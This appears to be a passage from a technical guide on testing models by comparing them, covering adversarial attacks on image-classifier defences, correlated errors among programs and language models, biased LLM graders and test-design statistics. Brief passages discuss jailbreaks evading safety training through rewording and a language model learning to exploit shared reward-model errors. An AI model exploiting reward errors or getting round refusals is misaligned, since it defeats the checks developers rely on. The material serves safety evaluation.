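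A 2022 study seems to suggest the opposite. In *On Attacking Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks*, Zeng, Yue and colleagues trained models on MNIST digits and tested them on pictures of letters, which the models should have rejected. Their attack lowered the rejection rate from 44% to 26% for a deep ensemble and from 69% to 1% for another method, DUE. However, they attacked the ensemble in one step and the other methods in ten.

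A second experiment by Zeng and colleagues suggests that the single-step attack was too weak. They trained an ensemble on CIFAR-10 and tested it on photographs of house numbers. It rejected 53% of them without an attack, but 76% when the attack could change each pixel by up to 0.063. A larger limit can't make a model safer, because the attacker can always choose a smaller change. The single step probably went too far and made the pictures look stranger. The study therefore doesn't show that ensembles resist such attacks better than other methods.

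### Comparing defended and undefended versions

An attack on a defended model may fail because the defence has removed a weakness, or only because it has made the weakness harder to find. The latter happens in gradient masking, where the gradient no longer points towards small input changes that would fool the model. An attack that follows the gradient then fails, even though such changes still exist.

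In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) compared versions of the defence to find out which was happening. This defence takes several copies of a picture at different resolutions, adds random noise, and uses a single network to make a separate prediction from each of several internal layers. It then combines the predictions using a rule called CrossMax.

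CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores. Then, for each class, it subtracts the highest score across layers from every layer's score for that class. Finally, it uses the third-highest resulting score for each class, which limits the influence of any single layer.

The defended network had 61.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. To check whether the original evaluation was strong enough, the researchers altered the network so that every picture had some small change that would fool it. The original attack found such a change for only 60% of pictures, so its failures were weak evidence of robustness.

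They then made a variant of the defended network that replaced CrossMax with a plain average. Attacks on this variant succeeded more often, which could have meant that CrossMax gave real protection or that it masked the gradients. To find out which, they tested the defended network on the pictures they had built to fool the variant. If CrossMax had removed the weakness, most of those pictures should have failed. The table shows the defended network's accuracy under progressively stronger attacks, based on 100 test pictures from each dataset.

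| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Gradient search on the defended network | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Gradient search on the variant, then transfer | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, averaging over the defence's random noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more steps and other refinements | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best result from two kinds of attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

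The transferred pictures fooled the defended network more often than pictures built directly against it. An attacker with direct access has more information, so a well-designed direct attack should do at least as well as a transferred one. Since the direct attack did worse, CrossMax must have been obstructing the search for pictures that fool the network.

The test is much less informative if the transferred attack fails. The defence may have removed the weakness, or the two versions may have different weaknesses, in which case a better attack could still succeed. A tester who stopped after the transfer test would have overestimated this defence's accuracy at 32.6%, three times the final figure.

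Attacks can also be faulty. An earlier version of the evaluation by Zhang and colleagues overstated the damage because a programming error allowed changes up to ten times larger than the limit. Stanislav Fort, one of the inventors of the defence, found the mistake. For the corrected evaluation, the researchers saved the altered pictures and checked them with a separate program.

The attack on feature squeezing shows that a defence can also make a classifier harder to fool without making it secure. Reducing the number of colours involves rounding, which leaves no usable gradient, so He and colleagues searched on a version without rounding and checked whether each altered picture still fooled the classifier after rounding. They succeeded on every MNIST digit they attacked, but the average change needed rose from 1.38 with no defence to 3.86. Smoothing the digits did not help. With the filter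 that the defence's inventors had found most accurate, the attack needed an average change of 1.29.

A developer can make similar comparisons between versions of a language model with different safety training or filters. The versions should come from the same pretrained model because Chang and colleagues found that changing the pretraining seed alone can change which jailbreaks work. The developer also needs jailbreaks developed separately against each version. Testing only with prompts that worked on the undefended model may show that the defence blocks those exact prompts, but not whether it blocks reworded ones.

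Gradient masking may matter less here than it does for image classifiers, because people can write jailbreaks by hand, without gradients. But a defence can still cause a fixed set of prompts to miss a weakness. A model that has learned to refuse well-known templates, for example, may look secure until someone changes the wording.

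## When models agree on the same wrong answer

If every model makes the same mistake, comparing them does not reveal it. Software engineers faced this problem long before anyone trained several copies of a neural network, because they wanted to rely on agreement between programs in aircraft and railways.

### The Knight and Leveson experiment

In N-version programming, separate teams write versions of the same program, and a vote is taken among the versions' outputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the first proposal to 1978. If each version fails on one input in a thousand and the failures are independent, two given versions both fail on one input in a million.

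*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) described several such systems already in service. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps on the wings, and the system disconnected itself if their outputs differed by more than a set amount. Railway signals near Gothenburg turned red if two programs disagreed. Some engineers also wanted to use a second version for testing, accepting any output on which the two versions agreed.

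All of these uses depend on the versions failing independently, so Knight and Leveson tested whether they do. At two universities, 27 students each wrote a program for a simple missile defence system. The program reads a set of radar points, checks 15 conditions (for example, whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given size) and outputs 241 yes-or-no values, including whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a shared set would have tended to remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a 28th program that they had checked thoroughly.

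Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and the researchers' test statistic implies that independent failures would have produced only about 126. Eight programs failed at once on two of the inputs. The shared faults that the researchers analysed all involved programs from both universities, so they can't be explained simply by students at the same university learning the same bad habits.

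Two programs that fail on the same input may get different values wrong among the 241, and a full comparison would expose the disagreement. But the launch decision is a single yes-or-no value, so two wrong decisions always match.

About half of the 45 faults occurred in more than one program. One of the conditions asks whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student checked only one of these cases. This fault caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those inputs. But programs that share a fault don't always fail together. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because of rounding. Each of their programs failed between 71 and 206 times for this reason, but the fault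 made two or more fail together on only eight inputs.

Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are simply harder, so different programmers get them wrong. They also suggest that compilers and tests catch individual slips more easily than common misconceptions, so a larger proportion of the faults left in the finished programs would be shared. They concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts, not that it is useless. Their result comes from one problem and programs of at most 1,004 lines.

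### Why independent work leads to joint failures

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown why programmers who never communicate can still fail together. Let $q(x)$ be the share of all possible programmers whose program would fail on input $x$. If a manager picks two programmers at random and they work separately, the chance that both fail on $x$ is $q(x)^2$. Averaged over all inputs, the chance of a joint failure is

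$$\mathbb{E}[q^2] = (\mathbb{E}[q])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(q).$$

The first term on the right is what independence predicts. The second is the variance of $q$, which is zero only if every input is equally difficult.

Suppose that half of all programs fail on each input in a certain tenth of the inputs, and none fail on the rest. The average failure rate is 0.1 × 0.5 = 5%, so if two randomly chosen programs failed independently, both would fail on 0.05² = 0.25% of inputs. But both fail at a rate of 0.1 × 0.5² = 2.5%, ten times as high. The difference of 2.25 percentage points is the variance of $q$, the share of programs that fail on a given input.

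The table compares this example with three others that have the same average failure rate. Each output is yes or no, so two wrong outputs always match.

| Chance that a random version fails | One version fails | Two versions fail together | Two versions disagree | A majority of three fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% on every input | 5% | 0.25% | 9.5% | 0.7% |
| 50% on a tenth of inputs | 5% | 2.5% | 5% | 5% |
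| 80% on a sixteenth of inputs | 5% | 4% | 2% | 5.6% |
| 100% on a twentieth of inputs | 5% | 5% | 0% | 5% |

As the failures concentrate on fewer inputs, the versions disagree less but are no more accurate. Voting helps a great deal when all inputs are equally difficult, but not in the second example. In the third example, voting makes the system slightly worse, because most versions fail on the difficult inputs and outvote the few that are right.

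The formula also applies to retrained models if $q(x)$ is the share of training runs that get $x$ wrong. In Jordan's CIFAR-10 experiments, this share varied widely between images, so two runs must have failed on the same image more often than their accuracy alone would predict. Jordan's finding that errors are almost independent concerns one run's results on different images. A run that gets one image right is hardly more likely than other runs to get another image right.

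### Repeating the experiment with language models

Writing many versions of a program used to be expensive, but language models have made it cheap. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original missile defence specification to five AI coding tools. They used 23 language models and asked for programs in Python, Rust and Pascal, for a total of 69 combinations. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 random tests, and 27 of those never failed in a million further tests.

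Two or more programs failed on 429 of the same inputs, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. This comparison understates how alike most of the faulty programs were, because about three quarters of the expected overlap comes from one program that failed on 10,469 inputs, far more than any other. The Pascal programs alone had 419 joint failures, compared with 2.7 expected.

Using different programming languages didn't prevent shared failures. In 146 pairs of programs written in different languages, both programs failed at least once, and in 81 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs. Most of the failures came from one mistake in geometry. The specification requires the smallest circle that contains three points, but many programs computed the circle that passes through all three, which is too large if the points form an obtuse triangle.

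Voting still helped when Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible groups of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. More than half of the 387 comes from the one very bad program, which any two good ones can outvote. The gain looks smaller in the share that never failed, which was 56% of single programs and 68% of groups. Voting can't correct the circle mistake if two of the three programs make it.

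Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues studied a wider range of problems in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026). They had 12 language models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five programming languages, using three styles of prompt, and kept the solutions that passed three basic tests. For each pair of solutions to a problem, they counted the tests that both failed. If two solutions fail $F_i$ and $F_j$ of $T$ tests independently, they should both fail $F_iF_j/T$ on average. For example, solutions that fail 4 and 5 of 10 tests should share 2 failures on average. On average, 65.9% of pairs shared significantly more failures than this, rising to 71.8% on edge cases, such as the largest allowed input.

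The researchers also measured how much of the benefit of voting this overlap removed. A single solution passed every test 88% of the time, compared with 90% for a vote of three and 91% for a vote of five. These gains were only 43% and 44% of what voting would have produced if the solutions had failed independently. When all the solutions came from the same model, the shares fell to 27% and 24%. Changing the prompt style made hardly any difference, so asking one model the same question in several ways is a poor substitute for asking several models.

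### Language models that choose the same wrong option

With multiple-choice questions, a researcher can check whether two models that are both wrong chose the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) did this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using published answers from two leaderboards. They used 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions from a HuggingFace leaderboard, and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions from Helm, a Stanford leaderboard. For each pair of models, they calculated how often the two gave the same answer on questions both got wrong.

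When two models both answered a Helm question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question has three wrong options, so two models choosing among them at random would match a third of the time. On the HuggingFace leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, models matched 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% for random choice.

Random choice is a low baseline for agreement, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Suppose that models that miss a question choose one wrong option 75% of the time, another 15% and the last 10%. Two such models would match in 0.75² + 0.15² + 0.10² = 59.5% of cases, even if they chose independently. The 60% figure therefore shows that language models often make the same mistake, but not that they do so because they are built alike. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't account for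 some questions being harder than others or some wrong answers being closer to correct.

Differences between pairs are more informative because all the models answered the same questions. The table shows the researchers' regression estimates of how much more often wrong answers matched for certain pairs. The last row applies when both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average.

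| Property of the pair | HuggingFace (points) | Helm (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | +6.6 | +2.2 |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 | – |
| Both more accurate than average | +5.0 | +13.5 |

Company and architecture have real but fairly small effects. The regression explains only 34% of the variation between pairs on HuggingFace and 61% on Helm, so much of the similarity must come from things the researchers could not measure. For example, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between them.

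On Helm, more accurate models are much more likely to agree on the same wrong answer, which is worrying because developers mostly want to use accurate models. Goel and colleagues also report that language models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite for code, where stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. The first study compared which wrong options models chose and the second compared which tests their programs failed, so one result doesn't refute the other. But it is too early to say that better models always share more of their errors.

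Shared errors matter most when people rely on several models for different opinions. Kim and colleagues had 20 language models rate how well 60 applicants fitted 30 jobs, then simulated a market in which each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model rated highest. With 20 firms using randomly chosen models, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If each firm had chosen its applicants at random, about 0.3% (0.75²⁰) would have got none. Some of the applicants without interviews were probably unsuitable, but an applicant whom one model underrates can't count on a fairer rating from the next firm's model.

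### Models that judge or train each other

Developers often use one language model to grade another's answers. If the grader relies on its own knowledge to mark answers, it will accept any wrong answer it would have given itself. Suppose a grader answers 80% of the questions correctly and a weaker model answers 60% correctly. They are both right on 55% and both wrong on 15%, and they give the same wrong answer to 60% of the questions they both miss. The grader marks 55% + 0.60 × 15% = 64% of the weaker model's answers as correct, 4 points too many. It also marks as wrong the 5% of answers that only the weaker model got right. Kim and colleagues found both effects in real data. Graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

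Goel and colleagues tested whether AI graders favour models similar to themselves, using nine graders and 39 other models on 8,707 questions. The models answered each question once as multiple choice, which measured their accuracy, and once in their own words for the grader to mark. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the smaller Qwen model had scored only 41% on the multiple-choice questions and the Llama model 51%. Across the nine graders, the correlation between a model's grade and its similarity to the grader averaged 0.84. Some of this correlation arises because accurate models are more similar to a good grader, but after the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlations were still between 0.35 and 0.65. Choosing a grader from another company therefore doesn't guarantee a fair grade.

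Similarity also limits what one model can learn from another. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on answers from smaller ones, across 12 model pairs and 15 datasets. The larger model improved more on tasks where it was less similar to the smaller one, presumably because the smaller model had learned more on those tasks that the larger one had not.

### Forecasts and estimates

Correlated errors also occur when the answer is a number, but measuring them takes some care. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probabilities of 568 events from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. The error was the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The three models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and Spiro concludes from this that the models work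 like a single forecaster with some noise.

That conclusion is much too strong, because each error includes the outcome, which is the same for all the models. Suppose two forecasters ignore the question and independently pick a random number between 0 and 1, and half of the events happen. The shared outcome has a variance of 1/4 and each random forecast has a variance of 1/12, so the correlation between the two errors is (1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 0.75. That is nearly as high as the correlation for the three language models, even though the two forecasters have nothing in common. A more convincing sign of shared error is that all three models overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

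*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) avoids most of this problem. The researchers collected 2.51 million answers from 15 language models to 529 questions that require a rough estimate of a quantity. They measured errors in orders of magnitude, so an estimate ten times too high has an error of 1. All 15 models guessed too high for small quantities and too low for large ones, which alone would make their errors correlated. After the researchers removed this trend, the average errors of different models on the same question still had correlations between 0.60 and 0.69.

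Researchers asked each model each question many times. About 90% of the variance in a typical model's errors came from differences between questions and 10% from differences between repeated answers, so averaging 30 answers to each question reduced the error by only 1.7%.

The researchers then let groups of five copies of a model read each other's answers and revise their own over two rounds. The typical spread of answers within a group fell by 93%, and for 12 of the 15 models, at least three of the five copies gave the same number on at least half of the questions. The error that all the copies shared did not change. A tester who saw only the final answers might have taken this agreement as evidence that they were right, so testers should compare the answers that models give before seeing each other's.

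A group of five different models with similar accuracy had 6.6% less error than groups made up of copies of just one of them. But none of the 4,928 possible mixtures was significantly better than a group of copies of the single most accurate model.

### Where shared errors come from

Two models may give the same wrong answer because the question is hard, the answer key is wrong, they started from the same pretrained model, or they learned from the same data. Most of the studies above can't separate these causes, even though the causes have different consequences for a tester.

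If two models both give the right answer to a question but the answer key is wrong, a researcher will count an identical mistake. A few wrong keys can have a large effect. Suppose two models each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly, and their errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options. When both are wrong, they give the same answer a third of the time. If the key is wrong for 3% of the questions, the measured rate of matching errors rises to 73%, because accurate models are rarely both wrong and bad keys account for most of the cases where both are marked wrong. For models that are right 60% of the time, the same bad keys raise the rate only to 36%. Wrong keys could therefore explain some of the apparent rise in shared errors with accuracy, at least on multiple-choice questions. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that 5.5% of the answers in their own key might be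 wrong. Removing those questions changed the average error across models by only 5.3%, so most of the shared error in their study must have another source.

Eckhardt and Lee showed that hard questions lead to shared errors even if the models have nothing else in common. To detect this cause, a tester can check whether people or systems with a very different background make similar errors. The students in the 1986 experiment shared no training data with today's language models, yet both groups made geometric mistakes in the same missile defence program. This suggests that some of these mistakes come from the problem itself. Difficulty may not explain all of the overlap, though, since the two groups' most common mistakes were different.

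Models that come from the same pretrained model have much more in common than models that only learned from similar text. On Helm, two Llama models, one of which was built from a close relative of the other, gave the same wrong answer to 97% of the questions that both missed. In their jailbreak study, Chang and colleagues separated the effect of shared pretraining from that of shared data. Models from the same pretraining run had almost the same weaknesses, while models from separate runs differed nearly as much when trained on the same data as when trained on different data.

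Reward models show the same pattern. A reward model scores a language model's replies, and developers use the scores in post-training to teach the language model which replies people prefer. If the reward model overrates some kind of reply, training pushes the language model towards it. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tried to prevent this by combining the scores of several reward models. Reward models from the same pretraining run tended to give high scores to the same bad replies, including some that reward models from other runs gave low scores. Ensembles with different pretraining seeds therefore worked better than ensembles with only different fine-tuning seeds, although both worked better than a single reward model. Even ensembles with different pretraining seeds didn't solve the problem, because all of their members shared some errors that the language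 model learned to exploit.

The remaining overlap between separate pretraining runs could come from shared data, hard questions or similar training methods. Data can cause shared errors, as with the surgical ink that misled the skin-lesion classifier. It is much harder to say how much of the overlap between commercial language models comes from data, because companies rarely publish what they trained on, and most of them use the same public web pages. Changing the data recipe had only a small effect in the jailbreak study, but that doesn't settle the question, since different recipes can contain much of the same text or produce the same behaviour.

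### The effective number of models

When a tester averages numerical estimates, she can calculate how much correlated errors reduce the benefit. Suppose $n$ models have errors that average zero, each with variance $\sigma^2$, and every pair of errors has correlation $r$. The variance of the average of the $n$ errors is the sum of $n$ variances and $n(n-1)$ covariances, divided by $n^2$:

$$\frac{n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)r\sigma^2}{n^2} = \frac{\sigma^2\,[1+(n-1)r]}{n}.$$

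The average of $m$ independent errors has variance $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal and solving for $m$ gives the effective number of models,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}.$$

For 15 models with a correlation of $r = 0.65$, in the middle of the range that Fortuna and Bertalanič found, $n_{\text{eff}}$ is 15 / (1 + 14 × 0.65) = 1.49. Averaging all 15 is only about as good as averaging one and a half independent models, and reduces the typical error by about 18%. Adding more models would hardly help, because $n_{\text{eff}}$ can never exceed $1/r$, here 1.54. If the models share a bias, averaging helps even less, because it doesn't remove the bias. In the estimation study, all 15 models guessed too high on average.

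The same formula doesn't work for majority votes, because the result of a vote depends on more than the correlation between pairs. Consider two collections of programs that give yes-or-no outputs. In the first, each program has a 50% chance of failing on a tenth of the inputs and never fails on the rest, as in the earlier example. In the second, every program fails on 2.43% of the inputs, and each has a 2.63% chance of failing on any other input. In both collections, a single program fails on 5% of inputs, two fail together on 2.5%, and the correlation between their failures is 0.47, so the formula gives both the same effective number. But a majority vote of three programs is wrong on 5% of inputs in the first collection and only 2.6% in the second.

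A majority vote is wrong whenever more than half of the voters are wrong, so its reliability depends on how $q(x)$, the probability that a voter is wrong on input $x$, is distributed over the inputs. Adding voters makes the result more reliable where $q(x)$ is below one half and less reliable where it is above. Eckhardt and Lee therefore calculate the failure rate of a vote from the whole distribution of $q$, and doubt that a single correlation coefficient can capture it.

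A tester who looks for disagreement also needs to know the share of inputs on which every model gives the same wrong answer. With yes-or-no outputs, this is the average of $q(x)^n$ for $n$ models. In the first collection, it falls from 2.5% with two programs to 0.3% with five and 0.01% with ten, so a tester who keeps adding programs will eventually see a disagreement on almost every input where any program can fail. In the second collection, all the programs fail on the same 2.43% of inputs, so the share never falls below that. The second collection is better for voting but worse for finding errors by comparison, and a tester who knew only how often pairs of programs fail together could not tell which collection she had.

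## Designing a test and acting on its result

Comparing models cannot show how often they all give the same wrong answer, so a tester has to set aside some effort for labelling from the start. She also has to decide what kind of unreliability she is looking for, because that determines which models she needs. A workable plan has seven steps:

1. State the question. To learn whether a refusal would survive retraining, she needs several training runs. To learn whether it survives rewording, she needs one model and several wordings. To learn whether an answer is right, she needs labels.
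2. Choose what to vary and keep everything else fixed. If the developer will pretrain the next version from scratch, vary the pretraining run. If the developer will only repeat the post-training, vary the post-training seed.
3. Post-train each pretrained model with at least two seeds. Differences between copies of one pretrained model then come from post-training, and any further differences come from pretraining.
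4. Sample several replies from each model to every prompt, at the temperature users will have.
5. Evaluate at least one model twice with fresh samples. This same-checkpoint control measures how much disagreement appears without any retraining.
6. Label the prompts that split the models, and also a random share of the prompts on which they all agree.
7. Report how much the result could change with other training runs, as well as with other prompts.

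### Dividing a fixed number of models

The third step raises the question of how many pretraining runs to pay for. Suppose a tester wants to estimate how often models trained on one data recipe fail. With $P$ pretraining runs and $K$ post-training seeds for each, the squared error of her average is typically

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{pre}}{P} + \frac{\sigma^2_{post}}{PK},$$

where $\sigma^2_{pre}$ and $\sigma^2_{post}$ are the variances that the two stages contribute. More post-training seeds shrink only the second term. In the 150-model jailbreak study by Chang and colleagues, a single model's failure rate typically differed from its recipe's average by 3.44 points, and pretraining contributed about 32 parts of the variance for every 19 from post-training. With those values, the formula gives the following errors.

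| Pretraining runs | Post-training seeds for each | Models | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.44 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 2.86 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2.43 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 1.79 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 | 1.40 |

Two models from separate pretraining runs give a better estimate than six copies of one run. Six separate runs with one seed each would be better still, but the tester could not tell which stage caused the differences. Three runs with two seeds each are a reasonable compromise. The ratio of 32 to 19 is very uncertain, so the table is only a rough guide.

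The seventh step is easy to get wrong because there are usually thousands of prompts and only a few runs. An interval calculated by resampling prompts can be very narrow, but it describes only the models already trained. To calculate an interval over runs, the tester can average the results of each run's post-trained copies and treat each average as one observation. If these averages have a standard deviation of 3.44 points, the usual 95% interval is ±8.5 points with three runs, ±4.3 with five and ±2.5 with ten. The interval is so wide with three runs because the tester also has to estimate the standard deviation from only three averages.

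Disagreement rates are measured between pairs of models, and those pairs overlap. Ten runs make 45 pairs, but each run appears in nine of them, so treating the pairs as independent would make the confidence interval much too narrow.

### A triage example

Suppose a developer compares a model it is about to release with several retrained copies on 10,000 prompts. On 200 of these prompts, the release model gives a faulty answer, one that a careful reviewer would reject. The models disagree on 820 prompts, and the release model's answer is faulty on 120 of those.

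| | Fault | No fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models split | 120 | 700 | 820 |
| Models agree | 80 | 9,100 | 9,180 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The precision of the test, the share of splits that are faults, is 120/820, or 15%. Its recall, the share of faults that it finds, is 120/200, or 60%. Reviewers will read 700 prompts on which the release model did nothing wrong, because either a retrained copy made the mistake or both answers were acceptable. Their time is still about seven times as productive as it would be with 820 prompts chosen at random, which would contain only about 16 faults.

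The test misses the other 80 faults because the models agree on those prompts. A real tester would have to estimate this number. Suppose reviewers label 500 of the 9,180 unanimous prompts, chosen at random, and find 4 faults. This suggests about 73 missed faults and a recall of 62%. But because the sample contains only 4 faults, the 95% interval runs from about 20 to 188 missed faults, which corresponds to a recall between 86% and 39%.

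A smaller sample could be misleading. If the reviewers labelled only 100 unanimous prompts, they would have a 42% chance of finding no faults, and the developer might conclude that the models are safe whenever they agree. Finding none in 100 is still compatible with a fault rate of 3%, or about 270 hidden faults.

The two groups of faults also need different repairs. When copies trained with the same recipe disagree, one may already give an acceptable answer, so switching to it might help. The developer should check that copy on fresh prompts, because the copy that did best on the original prompts was probably lucky. When every copy has the same fault, retraining with another seed is unlikely to help, and the developer needs different training data, a different training method or a filter.

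### How many models are enough

The answer depends on how rare a behaviour the tester wants to find. If a share $c$ of training runs would give the less common of two answers to a prompt, then $n$ runs all agree with probability

$$c^n + (1-c)^n.$$

If training runs split evenly on a prompt, three models will all agree 25% of the time, and ten will almost never all agree. If one run in ten differs, the models will all agree, and the test will miss the prompt, 73% of the time with three models, 35% with ten and 4% with thirty. A test with three models can therefore find many of the prompts on which the answer is close to a coin flip, but few of those on which only an occasional run differs.

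In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) examined how well a limited collection of models represents all the models a developer could have chosen. For each person in a dataset, they computed a conflict ratio, the share of models that give the less common prediction. It ranges from 0, when all the models agree, to 0.5, when they split evenly. They tested this mostly on decision trees, which classify a case through a series of simple checks.

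On one dataset, a special algorithm could list every sufficiently accurate decision tree of a certain kind, more than two million of them. For 52% of the people in the dataset, at least one tree disagreed with the others. Among only 500 trees trained in the ordinary way, the figure was 48%. It is encouraging that so few trees showed nearly as much disagreement, but nobody will pretrain 500 large language models for a test.

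Their advice on what to vary may be more useful. In an artificial dataset, they gave half of the points labels that no model could predict, so equally good models ought to conflict on them. When they trained 10,000 trees on the same 8,000 points, varying the seed and settings, the trees were too similar and the conflict ratios were much too low. Training 200 trees, each on a different random draw of 800 points, produced ratios much closer to the correct values. A collection that varies only the seed can therefore miss much of the arbitrariness that comes from which examples the developer happened to collect.

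How much this matters for neural networks is less clear, because a new seed already changes them a great deal. In the earlier experiments by Jiang and colleagues, networks trained on different pictures disagreed only somewhat more often than networks that differed just in their starting weights. The tree experiments also used a loose standard for equally good models, accepting any whose accuracy was within 10 points of the best. Frohnapfel and colleagues themselves warn that a conflict ratio of zero may only mean that the collection of models was not varied enough.

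### Claiming that one model is better

Developers often want to show that a new training method beats an old one. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, calculated how seed variation raises the evidence needed. If the uncertainty from the limited test set is $SE$, and the scores of the two methods vary between seeds with standard deviations $\delta_A$ and $\delta_B$, the total uncertainty in the difference is

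$$\sqrt{SE^2 + \delta_A^2 + \delta_B^2}.$$

A larger test set reduces only the first term. Sanchez and colleagues set both $\delta$ values to 1 point, a typical figure in published studies of medical images. In their simulations, a method needed a lead of more than 3 points for the chance that it was really no better to be safely below 5%. With a lead of 1 point, that chance is still 24% under the formula, even with an unlimited test set.

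The 3-point figure is probably too strict for large test sets. It relies on studies with only 16 to 188 test cases, and Jordan's analysis of image classifiers suggests that much of the spread between seeds on such small sets is chance variation on individual images. The formula may count some of that variation twice, once in $SE$ and again in $\delta$. Sanchez and colleagues acknowledge that they may overestimate the problem for large test sets, and they present their work as a simulation rather than a guide for decisions.

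The remedy is to train each method several times and compare the averages, which divides $\delta^2$ by the number of runs. With an unlimited test set, the lead required by the formula falls from about 2.3 points with one run each to about 1.0 with five. A hospital choosing between two finished models needs to consider only the uncertainty from the test set, because it will use one of those two models.

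### The cost, and testing with one checkpoint

Repeated pretraining takes a lot of computing time, even for models of modest size. Chang and colleagues cite a 2025 project by Madaan and colleagues that pretrained a 7-billion-parameter model ten times with different starting weights. At the roughly 15,000 processor-hours per run mentioned earlier, the ten runs took about 150,000 processor-hours. Three runs, the number in the jailbreak study, would take about 45,000.

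Most outside testers have only one checkpoint, which is enough for many purposes. Whether a particular model is safe to release depends on its own failures, even if a retrained copy would have behaved differently. The tester can sample many replies to each prompt to find prompts on which the model's answers vary, reword the prompts to test for input-fragility, and label a random sample of answers. A tester with access to the weights can also repeat the post-training or run the model at a different numerical precision.

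She cannot tell which failures come from the training data and which from the particular pretraining run, so her conclusions should apply only to the checkpoint she tested. A new pretraining run on the same data may need a separate search for jailbreaks. Public families of models with several pretraining runs can give her a rough idea of how much her results might change. In the family that Chang and colleagues used, a new run reversed about a quarter of the cases where one attack led another by 10 to 20 points, so she should treat a lead of that size on her checkpoint as provisional. Their post-trained models and the judge's labels for every prompt are public, so she could check her method of comparison on them before using it on her checkpoint.

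### Ensembles that abstain

A developer who has several models can keep using them after the test, and have the system decline to answer when they disagree. Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2022), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, turned this into a statistical test. They wanted people to get the same decision whichever seeds the developer happened to use. Their selective ensemble works as follows:

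1. Train $n$ models with independently chosen seeds.
2. For a new input, count the votes for the two most popular labels.
3. Compute the probability that a fair coin would divide those votes at least this unevenly, in either direction.
4. If this probability is no higher than a chosen limit $\alpha$, return the most popular label. Otherwise abstain.

If $\alpha$ is 5% and there are two labels, nine out of ten models must agree, because ten flips of a fair coin split 9 to 1 or more unevenly 2.1% of the time and 8 to 2 or more unevenly 10.9% of the time. With twenty models, fifteen must agree. An ensemble of five can never answer, because even a unanimous vote happens by chance 6.25% of the time. In the experiments, ensembles of five abstained on every input.

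Larger ensembles abstained far less. The table shows some of the results for models that differed only in their starting weights. The second column gives the share of test cases on which at least two individual models disagreed.

| Task | Single models disagree | Ten models abstain | Twenty models abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk, German data | 57.0% | 29.1% | 16.5% |
| Income above a threshold | 8.7% | 4.3% | 2.4% |
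| Seizure detection | 6.0% | 2.6% | 1.4% |
| Pictures of clothing | 6.1% | 5.9% | 3.6% |

Whenever two ensembles both labelled a test case, they gave it the same label. The German credit data had only 800 examples, which probably explains why the models trained on it were so unstable. The twenty-model ensemble was right on 66.4% of all cases in that data and abstained on 16.5%, so it was right on about 80% of the cases it answered. Single models were 73% accurate.

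The theory compares an ensemble with the mode prediction, the label that most models from the training recipe would choose. For any input, the probability that the ensemble returns a different label is at most $\alpha$. Now let $\beta$ be a limit on how often ensembles abstain. An ensemble fails to return the mode prediction with probability at most $\alpha + \beta$, either because it returns another label or because it abstains. Two ensembles can differ only if at least one of them fails in this way, so they differ with probability at most

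$$2(\alpha+\beta).$$

For the income task with twenty models and $\alpha = 5\%$, this limit would be about 15%. It is loose partly because an abstention by one ensemble counts as a disagreement. If only contradictory labels count, the same reasoning gives a limit of $2\alpha$.

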